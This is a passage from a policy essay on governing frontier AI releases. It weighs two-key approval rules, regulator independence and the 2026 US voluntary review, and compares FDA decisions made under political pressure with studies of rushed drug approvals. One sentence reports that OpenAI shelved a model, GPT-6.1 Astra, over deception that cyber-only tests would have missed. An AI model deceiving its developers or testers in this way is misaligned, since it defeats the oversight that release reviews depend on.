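| Either body | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.424 |
| The developer, plus either the regulator or an appeal panel | 0.072 | 0.109 | 0.165 |

A power to override safety holds belongs in the "either body" row, because the model is released if the developer approves it or if officials insist. Even if officials judge as well as the developer, giving them that power raises the chance of releasing a dangerous model from 0.20 to 0.36, but it nearly eliminates wrongful holds.

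Whether a second key is worth the extra delay depends on how much damage a faulty model could do. In the earlier invented example, a model has a 5 percent chance of a dangerous fault, delay costs $1 billion, and a faulty model does $50 billion of damage if its weights are open or $10 billion if it is hosted. Compared with a single decision-maker, a second key lowers the chance of releasing a faulty model by 0.16 and raises the chance of blocking a safe one by 0.09. In both cases, the expected cost of needless delay is about $86 million. With open weights, the second key saves an expected $392 million, after subtracting the cost of delaying the faulty model. With a hosted model it saves only $72 million, slightly less than the cost of needless delay. Congress could reasonably require two keys for open weights and one for hosted models.

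The figure of 0.136 applies when pressure works on both bodies at once. If it works only on the regulator, wrong approvals under a two-key rule rise only to 0.056. The rule therefore keeps most of its benefit as long as one of the two can resist. But a president can pressure both, for instance by dismissing the regulator and threatening the developer's government contracts.

The developer and the regulator can also make the same mistake without any political pressure. If the regulator reads only the developer's test results, both will miss any fault that those tests miss. For its approval to add much assurance, the regulator needs its own testers and access to the model.

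Officials would fairly complain that two keys nearly double the chance of blocking a safe model. But if the developer could appeal a regulator's refusal to a panel with the same error rates, that chance would fall to 0.109, barely more than with one body. The chance of releasing a dangerous model would be 0.072, still much lower than the 0.20 with one body.

A two-key rule will not satisfy people who want elected officials to have the final say, because the developer keeps its veto even in a war. The rule also suits model releases better than particular uses. Requiring a regulator's approval for each military use would give the regulator the kind of say in operations that Emil Michael accused Anthropic of wanting.

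### Whether a regulator can be independent

Seven former FDA commissioners, who had served presidents of both parties, proposed in *Health Affairs* in 2019 that Congress take the agency out of the Department of Health and Human Services and make it independent to shield its scientific decisions from political interference. Under such a law, a health secretary could not have overruled the agency on emergency contraception, as Kathleen Sebelius did in 2011.

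Congress has traditionally protected independent agencies from the president by giving their leaders fixed terms and letting the president remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, had this protection for more than a century. In March 2025 President Trump fired the commission's two Democrats without citing any of the permitted reasons. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

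On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that protecting FTC commissioners from being fired at will by the president is unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them. By his reasoning, the president must be able to fire the people who use that power, so that they answer to him and he answers to voters. This is the democratic argument for official control, and it now has the force of constitutional law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong" in her dissent, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

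An AI licensing agency would probably write rules, decide applications and punish violations, so Congress probably could not now protect its head from dismissal. The Supreme Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is different, insofar as it follows the tradition of the early national banks, but an AI regulator has no comparable history. The former commissioners' plan would still prevent a health secretary from overruling the FDA, but it would not prevent a president from firing a commissioner who refused to approve a drug.

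Even if a president dismisses a regulator, the successor still has to find that the model meets the standard in the statute before it can be released, and a court can set aside a license that the evidence does not support. Congress can require a bipartisan commission, but NPR points out that nothing now stops a president from firing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty, as Trump did at the FTC.

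Officials can also weaken an agency without firing anyone. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order. The center could keep testing, but outsiders could no longer see the results and judge whether later decisions were consistent with them.

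A state agency could hold the second key, since no president can fire its staff, but Congress could override the state law that created it. The developer's own key is harder for a president to take over. *Slaughter* strengthens the case for a two-key rule over leaving release to a federal regulator alone, because a president may soon be able to replace the regulator but would still have to persuade or compel the company.

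### The voluntary review of 2026

The executive order behind that pause is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses those tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose together which partners get early access.

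Earlier drafts of the executive order had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing. Because the tests cover only cyber capabilities, the review would probably not have caught the deception that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

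A voluntary government request can be enough to delay a model's broad release. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of partners, at the government's request. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The administration cleared the company for a broad launch twelve days later, on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

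Accounts differ on how closely officials controlled the list of customers. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. PYMNTS describes them as partners "approved by the administration", and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government had vetted them. Whichever account is right, OpenAI needed the government's agreement in practice, if not in law, to sell its product widely.

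The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes this system as licensing that is voluntary "in name only". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation largely agrees, writing in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", apparently including the administration. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

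The result resembles a two-key rule in which the president controls one key and has not published the test for using it. The White House finished its review framework around the start of August but decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In September, a coalition from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models it covered.

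Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published cyber test could help attackers, or help developers train a model to pass it. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish who decides, how long they may take and how a company can appeal. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, whose rules on evaluating models are public.

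Secret rules also make it easier to abuse the power to delay a launch. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration could extract concessions from a developer whose revenue depends on the administration's approval. RUSI adds that without a common standard each company has to bargain alone, and that a company already designated a supply chain risk has little leverage to refuse. The power to block a release could therefore help officials override a safety hold, for example by delaying a developer's next model until the developer lifts a usage restriction on another.

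*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request. An American official told Politico that the companies are American and that the US wants to secure its own systems before partners get the models. Anthropic appears to have agreed, since it did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model.

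The security argument is plausible for a model that is good at finding software flaws. Still, the British institute is one of the few government testers that an American president cannot silence or reorganize. It has no power to stop a release, and it relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. It is useful because it can catch faults that the developer and the US government both missed, but it has less chance to do this before a launch if it has to wait its turn.

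### Rules from Congress, decisions from others

To turn the current review into a mandatory permit system, a president would need authority from an existing statute, which the June order does not cite, or a new law, according to Just Security. Alan Rozenshtein wants legislators to set the rules for military AI. That approach could also work for general releases, with Congress writing the rules for all models and an agency applying them to each one.

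The Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Any restriction would require disclosure and court review, and Congress might also be able to overturn it. The Center cites two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such rules. These safeguards apply to orders that block a model, so a law containing only them would leave officials free to argue that the Defense Production Act lets them force a release.

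General rules leave the hard technical questions to the agency. Models change faster than Congress passes laws, and Anderljung and colleagues want technically informed processes to update the requirements regularly. But the more Congress leaves to the agency, the more a president can influence by choosing who runs it. Congress could limit this by writing the most important thresholds into the statute itself, but they might soon go out of date.

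The law creating a regulator would also have to specify what happens if the regulator does nothing. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. If inaction counts as approval, an administration can get a dangerous model past the regulator by cutting its staff, but if it counts as refusal, the same cuts can keep a safe model off the market indefinitely.

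## Drugs and other products authorized under political pressure

The FDA already has the kind of licensing power that people propose for an AI regulator, and presidents and their aides have pressured the agency over particular products. Since 2020 they have done this, or critics say they have, over a malaria drug and a blood product for Covid-19, a gene therapy for a muscle disease, and fruit-flavored e-cigarettes.

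Pressure is hard to prove because officials who give in to it rarely say so. An exception came in 2009, when the FDA conceded that members of Congress had influenced its clearance of the Menaflex knee implant. Emails, public posts and on-the-record testimony are good evidence of pressure. Anonymous sources and accusations by people with a grievance are weaker evidence, and some of the best-known claims about these four products are supported only by these.

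### Hydroxychloroquine

Doctors have used hydroxychloroquine for decades against malaria and lupus. In March 2020 they had no proven treatment for Covid-19, and a French team reported encouraging results from a study of 36 patients. Other scientists criticized the study's size and methods. President Trump said on March 19 that the drug "could be a game changer". Two days later he cited the French study on Twitter and demanded that doctors start using the drug immediately.

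Doctors could already prescribe hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, since US law lets them use an approved drug for other conditions. The government wanted an emergency use authorization (EUA) so that it could give hospitals donated pills from the national stockpile. Rick Bright, who ran BARDA, the federal agency that funds emergency drugs and vaccines, was the main opponent. On March 28, 2020, the FDA issued an EUA limited to hospital patients. In a whistleblower complaint that May, Bright said his superiors had wanted to make the drug widely available without close medical supervision, and that he had accepted the limited EUA as a compromise.

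The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis gave the fullest account of what happened behind the scenes. Democrats ran the subcommittee, but its main witness was Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, whom Trump had appointed. The subcommittee found that Alex Azar, the health secretary, told Hahn to look at the drug after a Fox News host discussed a manufacturer on air. The television doctor Mehmet Oz also sent the White House several emails supporting the drug, one of which reached Hahn on the day of the authorization. These messages show strong interest from Hahn's superiors, but none contains an order to authorize the drug.

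Bright also alleged that the health department had moved him to a lesser job in April because he resisted. Azar answered that Bright had signed the request for the EUA himself, which was true but is also consistent with Bright's account of a compromise. According to Bright's lawyers, the federal office that handles such complaints found reasonable grounds to believe that the department had retaliated.

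The decision had some justification at the time. The legal standard for an EUA is low, doctors knew the drug's side effects from using it to treat other diseases, and hospitals had little else to offer. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who heads a consumer group, still calls the evidence "skimpy" and says the agency "caved in to pressure from the White House".

Evidence against hydroxychloroquine then mounted quickly. In mid-April Hahn's principal deputy warned him about a study suggesting that chloroquine, a close relative covered by the same EUA, was unsafe. On April 24 the FDA told the public that both drugs could disrupt heart rhythm. In June the British RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned hospital patients to treatments, found no benefit. In its final results, 27 percent of patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25 percent of those on usual care, a difference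 small enough to be due to chance. The FDA revoked the EUA on June 15, 79 days after issuing it.

It is hard to say how many people the authorization harmed. Lurie notes that the FDA had received reports of heart problems, including 25 deaths, but such reports do not establish that the drug was the cause. Some of the harm came more from promotion of the drug than from the EUA. Prescriptions rose by nearly 2,000 percent in March, but the EUA came only three days before the end of the month. An Arizona man died after swallowing a form of chloroquine meant for aquarium fish. Lurie also asks how many people with lupus went without a drug that works for them.

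The best-documented pressure came after the revocation. Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, kept telling Hahn that the drug worked and met the legal standard for an EUA. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee that some of these conversations amounted to inappropriate pressure. Navarro's medical adviser, Steven Hatfill, drafted a new request and chose a Detroit hospital system to submit it, so that it would not come from the White House. He told a doctor there, "NEVER mention the White House together with my name". The request would have extended the drug's use to people with early infections and people not yet infected.

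The FDA refused the request in August. Senator Ron Johnson, who supported it, reported after meeting the White House chief of staff that almost nobody else in the administration wanted to be involved with the drug. By then, Hahn could cite a large trial. A developer whose safety hold rests on a "holistic judgment", as OpenAI's framework puts it, is closer to Hahn's position in March, when he had no such trial to cite.

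### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, and it contains their antibodies. Hahn said the FDA struggled to persuade academic researchers to test it against Covid-19 in randomized trials. In April 2020 the agency started a program with the Mayo Clinic instead. Thousands of hospital patients got plasma through the program, but it had no untreated group to compare them with.

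By the end of July, the FDA was preparing to issue an EUA in about two weeks. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and other officials objected that the data did not show the treatment worked. The FDA put off the decision so it could gather more data.

Trump was angry about the delay. Hahn testified that Collins had described the president's "dismay" at NIH "roadblocks". According to press reports, Trump told Collins "you doctors are killing me" and wanted the EUA by August 21, the Friday before the Republican convention. The subcommittee obtained a text message consistent with that deadline. Hahn's chief of staff wrote that Friday that she would like to be able to tell the White House chief of staff "it's done". On Saturday Trump publicly accused the FDA of stalling until after the election. Hahn called him that afternoon to say a decision was close or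 already made. The FDA issued the EUA on Sunday, and the convention opened on Monday.

The FDA had been heading toward authorizing plasma before Trump complained. Its reviewers concluded that plasma met the "may be effective" standard, but added that only randomized trials could settle whether it worked. Peter Marks, who ran the agency's center for vaccines and other biological products, had been waiting for an analysis of new plasma samples and reported the results to Hahn on Saturday evening. Trump's pressure probably affected the date more than the decision.

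The officials then misrepresented the evidence. Marks had told Hahn about a 35 percent improvement in survival among some patients. At a White House press conference, Hahn said this meant plasma would have saved 35 of 100 people sick with Covid-19. Trump and Azar made similar claims.

The Mayo Clinic's published figures show the mistake. After seven days, 8.9 percent of patients who got plasma rich in antibodies had died, compared with 13.7 percent of those who got plasma with few antibodies. The death rate was about 35 percent lower in the first group, but the difference was only 4.8 percentage points, or roughly 5 patients in 100. Both groups got plasma, so the difference doesn't directly measure how patients would have done without it. Hahn apologized on Twitter the next day without clearing the statement through the administration, but Trump and Azar never corrected their own statements.

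Later trials mostly supported NIH's doubts. RECOVERY tested plasma in more than 11,000 hospital patients, and 24 percent died within 28 days whether or not they got it. But in a US trial published in 2022, giving antibody-rich plasma to outpatients soon after they fell ill cut the share later admitted to hospital from 6.3 to 2.9 percent. The FDA narrowed the EUA in February 2021 to antibody-rich plasma, mainly for patients early in their illness, and that December to patients with weakened immune systems. Plasma therefore seems to help some people, but probably not most of the hospital patients covered by the original EUA.

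Hahn resisted pressure more successfully in the next dispute. In September 2020 the FDA drafted guidance asking vaccine makers to follow trial participants for a median of at least two months after their last dose, which would have pushed any authorization past the November election. Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, and others objected, and Trump called the guidance "a political move". The White House blocked it for weeks, but on October 6 the FDA published the same standard in an appendix to papers for an advisory meeting. Hahn told the White House that the FDA was publishing it but did not ask permission. Meadows called later that day to say the guidance was approved.

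According to press reports, Meadows told Hahn on December 11 to authorize Pfizer's vaccine by the end of the day or resign. Hahn testified only that Meadows was emphatic about speed and made an unfinished remark that might have been about Hahn's job. The FDA issued the EUA that day. Hahn had already told Meadows the previous evening, after the outside advisers met, that the agency had decided to go ahead, so any threat could have sped up the authorization very little.

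### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the muscles of boys and usually kills them as young adults. A single infusion of modified virus carries a gene for a shortened version of the muscle protein they lack. The FDA can stop new infusions, but doctors cannot reverse one that a boy has already received.

The FDA first approved Elevidys in 2023, for boys aged four and five who could still walk. In 2024 it extended the approval to nearly all patients aged four and over, including those who could not walk, although the main trial had missed its primary goal. Both times Marks overruled reviewers who doubted that the therapy worked. In 2016, a senior FDA official had similarly approved eteplirsen, another drug from the same manufacturer, Sarepta, over reviewers' objections.

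In the first half of 2025, two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after taking Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys, and the company stopped supplying it to patients who could not walk. In July, Sarepta disclosed that an adult had also died of liver failure in a trial of another of its gene therapies, which used the same type of virus. On July 18, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused to stop supplying boys who could walk, but agreed three days later.

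Vinay Prasad, who had replaced Marks as head of the center that spring, had long criticized the evidence for the therapy. Families protested that during a pause their sons would lose muscle they could never regain, a serious objection because the disease only gets worse. The right-wing activist Laura Loomer attacked Prasad online as disloyal to Trump, and *Wall Street Journal* opinion writers attacked his approach to new drugs.

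The FDA had meanwhile begun investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil, the third known death of an Elevidys patient. Brazilian authorities judged it unrelated to the therapy, and the FDA agreed. On July 28, ten days after asking Sarepta to stop shipments, the agency recommended that the company resume them for patients who could walk. Shipments for patients who could not walk remained paused.

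Prasad left the FDA the next day. The health department said he did not want to be a distraction, but the press reported that the White House had forced him out. He returned less than two weeks later, at the FDA's request. He left after the reversal, so his departure cannot have caused it, though the campaign against him may have. The attacks on Prasad are on the public record, but the claim that someone above him ordered the reversal remains an allegation.

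There was also a credible medical reason to treat patients who can walk differently from those who cannot. Both teenagers who died of liver failure had lost the ability to walk. Patients at that stage tend to be older and heavier, and because doctors set the dose by weight, they usually receive more virus. In November 2025 the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk, added a boxed warning about liver failure, and required Sarepta to run a further safety study. The FDA thus kept the July compromise after a slower review, although the new label did not resolve the older dispute about how well the therapy works.

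### Fruit-flavored e-cigarettes

FDA scientists were ready to authorize the first fruit-flavored e-cigarettes in February 2026, but the agency's leaders stopped them. Glas, a small Los Angeles company, had applied in 2021. US law allows a new tobacco product only if it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", so the FDA has to weigh the benefit to adults who may give up cigarettes against the harm to young people who may start using nicotine. Under President Biden, the agency rejected more than 26 million applications for flavored vapes to keep them away from children, according to *After the FDA spent years rejecting over flavored vape products* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

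Glas locks its device until the buyer has used a phone app and a government ID to prove that they are at least 21, and the phone must then stay nearby for the device to work. FDA reviewers concluded that children were unlikely to use the product, but a deputy of Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, blocked the authorization, according to Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches*. Financial News (2026), summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* report, attributes the hold to a memo by Makary himself. Draft guidance that the FDA published in March gave a reason for caution. It noted a "current lack of real-world experience" with such locks, according to a letter from ten Democratic senators released by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026).

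Trump had promised during his 2024 campaign to "save" vaping. In early May he rebuked Makary for moving too slowly and asked advisers how much flavored vapes mattered to his young supporters, according to Reuters' *Trump pressures FDA's Makary to approve flavored vapes, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* relied on unnamed sources, so the rebuke is reported but not documented. Common Dreams cites a *New York Times* account of a lunch at Trump's Florida golf club, where executives of the tobacco companies Altria and Reynolds American complained about the FDA. Trump reportedly interrupted the lunch to call Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare, and complained to them.

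*Trump Bought Tobacco Stocks and Raked In Industry Donations* (Tahir, 2026) cites federal records showing that Reynolds gave $5 million to a pro-Trump political committee on April 30, and that Trump increased his holdings in Philip Morris this year to as much as $1.64 million. The donation and investments suggest a motive, but they do not prove that anyone bought the decision. They also do not explain the Glas authorization well, because Glas has never had ties to a tobacco company and would compete with the donors.

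On May 5 the FDA authorized Glas's mango, blueberry and two menthol products. It published its reasoning more than a month later, in *Director’s Summary of Glas G2 Electronic Cigarette Products* (2026). Glas had given its vapes to adults who smoked more than ten cigarettes a day and were not planning to quit. After three months, 12 to 18 percent had switched completely, and nearly half had cut their smoking by at least 50 percent. The FDA compared these results with published studies in which fewer than 6 percent of smokers quit after six to twelve months with little or no help. That comparison overstates the product's benefit, since some people who switch for three months will go back to cigarettes later.

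But the fruit and menthol flavors did not work significantly better than Glas's own tobacco flavor, which appeals less to teenagers. The FDA had normally required sellers of flavored vapes to show such an advantage. ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) notes that the menthol products of two other companies had met that requirement. The memo waives it for Glas because the lock should keep young people out.

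The evidence that the lock works is encouraging but limited. In Glas's tests, none of 43 people under 21 activated the device, while 83 to 96 percent of the adults did. With a sample that small, the lock could still fail to stop up to about 7 percent of people under 21. The FDA admits that the test was small and took place under controlled conditions, so it also restricted advertising and required Glas to report on how well its protections work.

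The memo is only six pages long, and its cancer figures are inconsistent. It estimates that the flavored products would cause about 286 to 2,000 cancers per 100,000 lifetime users, or 1.4 to 10 percent of the risk from cigarettes. Those percentages imply about 20,000 cancers per 100,000 smokers, but the memo gives 10,000. The vapes look much safer than cigarettes on either figure, but someone should have caught a twofold discrepancy in the main public justification for a disputed decision.

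The best argument for the authorization is that the FDA's reviewers had recommended it months before Trump's reported rebuke. Filter's *FDA Finally Authorizes Fruit-Flavored Vapes. Here’s What It Took*, by a vaping advocate who once owned a vape shop, adds that flavors help people move away from cigarettes and that cigarettes have no age lock. If Trump forced the decision, he overrode Makary, a political appointee, and sided with the agency's scientists. Makary may still have been right to want more evidence about the age lock.

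The guidance that followed a few days later is harder to defend. It lets companies sell some vapes and nicotine pouches before the FDA has finished reviewing them. Two staff members told the Associated Press that some of the officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of it only the night before. The agency also skipped the usual public comment period. Large tobacco companies are likely to benefit most, because few small firms can afford the studies needed to qualify. Nobody has said publicly who ordered the change, and the health department did not answer a question about its origins.

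Makary resigned on May 12. The senators' letter quotes the *New York Times* as reporting that he did so over the fruit-flavored vapes. But This Was News' *News on May 12, 2026* (2026), a digest of an Associated Press story, lists other opponents: drug company executives, anti-abortion groups angry about his handling of an abortion pill, and staff unhappy with his management. It adds that Kennedy reportedly decided to remove him and that the White House approved.

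In November, a week after Republicans lost the midterm elections, Makary told Politico that aides in the White House and the health department had pressed him to get "more vapes approved", and he described their conduct as corruption, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims* (2026). His firsthand account supports the reports from May, but he gave it after losing his job and named no particular order or official. The White House did not immediately reply to Politico. In May its spokesman had told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "Gold Standard Science" was the only thing guiding its health policy.

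It is too early to know how the authorization has affected users. The FDA said it may suspend or withdraw the products if use among young people rises notably. Any effect could be small, because by some estimates disposable Chinese vapes, many flavored and unauthorized, already account for 80 percent of US sales.

### The four cases compared

| Product | Who held it back, and why | Documented pressure | Alleged or reported pressure | Result |
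|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | Bright, over safety outside hospitals; later the FDA, after trials found no benefit | Trump's public demands; Navarro's campaign to restore the EUA | Retaliation against Bright | The FDA revoked the EUA after 79 days and refused a new one |
| Convalescent plasma | NIH officials, over weak data | Trump's public accusation; Hahn's testimony | Trump's August 21 deadline | Trials found no benefit for most hospital patients; the FDA narrowed the EUA |
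| Elevidys | The FDA, after deaths from liver failure | Families' protests; public attacks on Prasad | White House role in Prasad's exit and the reversal | Shipments resumed for patients who can walk; the later label kept that limit |
| Fruit-flavored e-cigarettes | Makary or his deputy, against the reviewers' advice | Makary's own account, given after he left | Trump's rebuke; the tobacco executives' lunch | The products are on sale; effects on users are unknown |

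## Whether pressured decisions turn out worse

Four disputed products cannot show whether political pressure makes safety decisions worse, because reporters and congressional committees investigate pressure mainly when a product has gone wrong or seems likely to. If an official pressures an agency and the product works well, often nobody outside the agency hears about it.

Pressure can appear to cause failures if reporters discover it mostly in the cases that turn out badly. Suppose officials press for 100 products and 10 turn out badly, the same failure rate as for products nobody pressed for. If reporters discover the pressure in 8 of the 10 bad cases but only 2 of the 90 good ones, the public will know of 10 pressured decisions, 8 of which failed. Pressure will seem to produce an 80 percent failure rate even though it made no difference.

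A fair test would compare many decisions, including routine ones. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on what besides trial data affects the FDA. Screening 10,226 database records and following up citations yielded 15 studies, ten of which mainly measured how fast the agency decided. None tested whether congressional lobbying or pressure from the administration changed its approval decisions. The nearest substitutes are studies of time pressure and of how often the FDA goes against its outside advisers.

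### Approvals just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. It had to finish 90% of its reviews within six months for priority drugs and twelve months (later ten) for the rest. Missing that target put tens of millions of dollars of staff funding at risk.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that approvals clustered just before these deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. FDA officials challenged the finding in the same journal within months. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) re-examined the question with data covering more years.

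Once the deadlines applied, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a pending priority drug in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such spike before 1992. In a sample of 337 drugs, Carpenter and colleagues compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year.

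For the near-deadline drugs, the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.27 times as high. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high, but withdrawals are so rare that this estimate is very imprecise. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 32.

Two studies disagreed on whether the timing of a review is linked to later safety problems. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings*, used an internal FDA database and found no link. Two of the researchers had also signed the 2008 challenge. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) found a link, though a weaker one than Carpenter's.

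| Study | Drugs | Later problems counted | Result for approvals near a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337, approved 1993–2007 | Black-box warnings and safety withdrawals, counted separately | Odds 3.27 and 6.92 times as high |
| Schick and colleagues | 219, submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009 | 30 drugs with new boxed warnings, 11 withdrawals | No association with review timing |
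| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | 123 events: boxed warnings, safety communications and 3 withdrawals | Rate 1.90 times as high |

Schick and colleagues had so few withdrawals and warnings that they could easily have missed a real effect. Downing and colleagues had more events because they also counted official safety communications, which are a milder sign of trouble.

Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of later safety events, so a quick review is not a bad sign in itself. Easy applications probably get through early, while hard ones take until the deadline. If so, some of the later safety problems come from the drugs rather than the rush. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure but concede that an observational study cannot rule out this kind of explanation.

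They guess that the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA settles the label and consults outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, agency staff complained of too little time for this work. A hurried label can leave out a dangerous dose or drug interaction even if approving the drug was right.

### The December rush

Regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that about 15 percent of US drug approvals between 1980 and 2016 came in December, roughly double the average for other months. In a sample from Europe and Asia, the figure was 21 percent. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea. The FDA reports its output by a fiscal year that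 ends in September, so an official quota does not explain the December peak. Cohen, Gurun and Li think reviewers simply like to finish pending work before a holiday or the end of a month or year.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The difference is statistically significant in the European data and just misses the usual 5 percent threshold in the American data. December drugs were no more novel than the others, and adjusting for how widely Americans used them did not remove the difference.

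Companies might time their riskiest applications to fall due in December, hoping for a lax review. Cohen and colleagues checked this by looking at drugs whose official deadline fell in that month. They found no extra adverse effects, which makes deliberate timing unlikely. But this result also casts some doubt on the rush itself as the cause. If rushing did the harm, drugs due in December should show at least some of it, unless few of them were approved that month.

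Cohen and colleagues also estimate the extra deaths linked to December approvals. About 77 drugs a year won approval in December in the US and Europe, and a typical drug had 1,200 adverse-effect reports. A 20 percent increase would add about 18,500 reports a year. Since 7.6 percent of American reports involve a death, that implies about 1,400 deaths a year. Less cautious assumptions raise the total to 9,000. These estimates are shaky because a report does not prove that the drug caused the death, and they leave out the people the drugs helped. Cohen and colleagues accept that if regulators are normally too strict, a rushed review could do more good than harm despite the extra side effects.

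### Going against outside advisers

Before some decisions, the FDA asks a committee of outside experts to vote in public, though it does not have to follow the vote. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 committee meetings held between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's action matched the vote in 262 of the 298 cases they could compare (88 percent).

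Studies seem to contradict each other on whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers when the two disagree. Daval and colleagues found 25 disagreements over new drugs, and in 20 of them the FDA approved a drug that its advisers had voted against. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found that the FDA was usually stricter. According to a summary by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, they found disagreements in 22 percent of 376 meetings, and the FDA was stricter in three quarters of those.

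The difference comes mostly from how long the researchers waited after the vote to check for approval. After one year, the FDA had still not approved 22 of the 149 drugs that the committees in Daval's study had endorsed, and had approved 8 of the 66 they had opposed. The agency was therefore stricter than the committees in 22 of 30 disagreements, or 73 percent, almost the same as in the earlier study. Over the following years it approved most of the remaining endorsed drugs and more of the opposed ones. The median gap between a negative vote and an approval was 700 days, long enough for a company to run another trial, so many of these approvals did not really overrule the committees.

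Some pressured decisions did turn out worse. The FDA approved the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib before trial results came in, although its advisers had voted to wait for them. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after advisers voted almost unanimously against it. Forrest and colleagues recount that a congressional inquiry later criticized how closely the agency had worked with the manufacturer.

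The high rate of agreement may also make the FDA look more willing to follow its advisers than it is, because the agency chooses when to consult them and can avoid a hostile vote by not calling the committee. Meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. None of these studies checked whether the drugs approved against advice did worse than the others, so they don't show how often the FDA was wrong to disagree with its experts.

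### From time pressure to political pressure

Carpenter and colleagues treat a deadline as a form of political control because Congress set it to make the agency move faster. But a deadline applies to every drug and lets reviewers decide whether to approve it, whereas an official who wants a particular product released has already chosen the outcome.

The deadline studies are therefore most useful where pressure makes people skip work. If officials had pushed OpenAI to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, the company would have lost time it wanted for repairs, and the drug evidence gives some reason to expect more faults. That evidence is much less relevant when an official overrules a finished review, because the tests are already complete and the two sides disagree about how much risk to accept.

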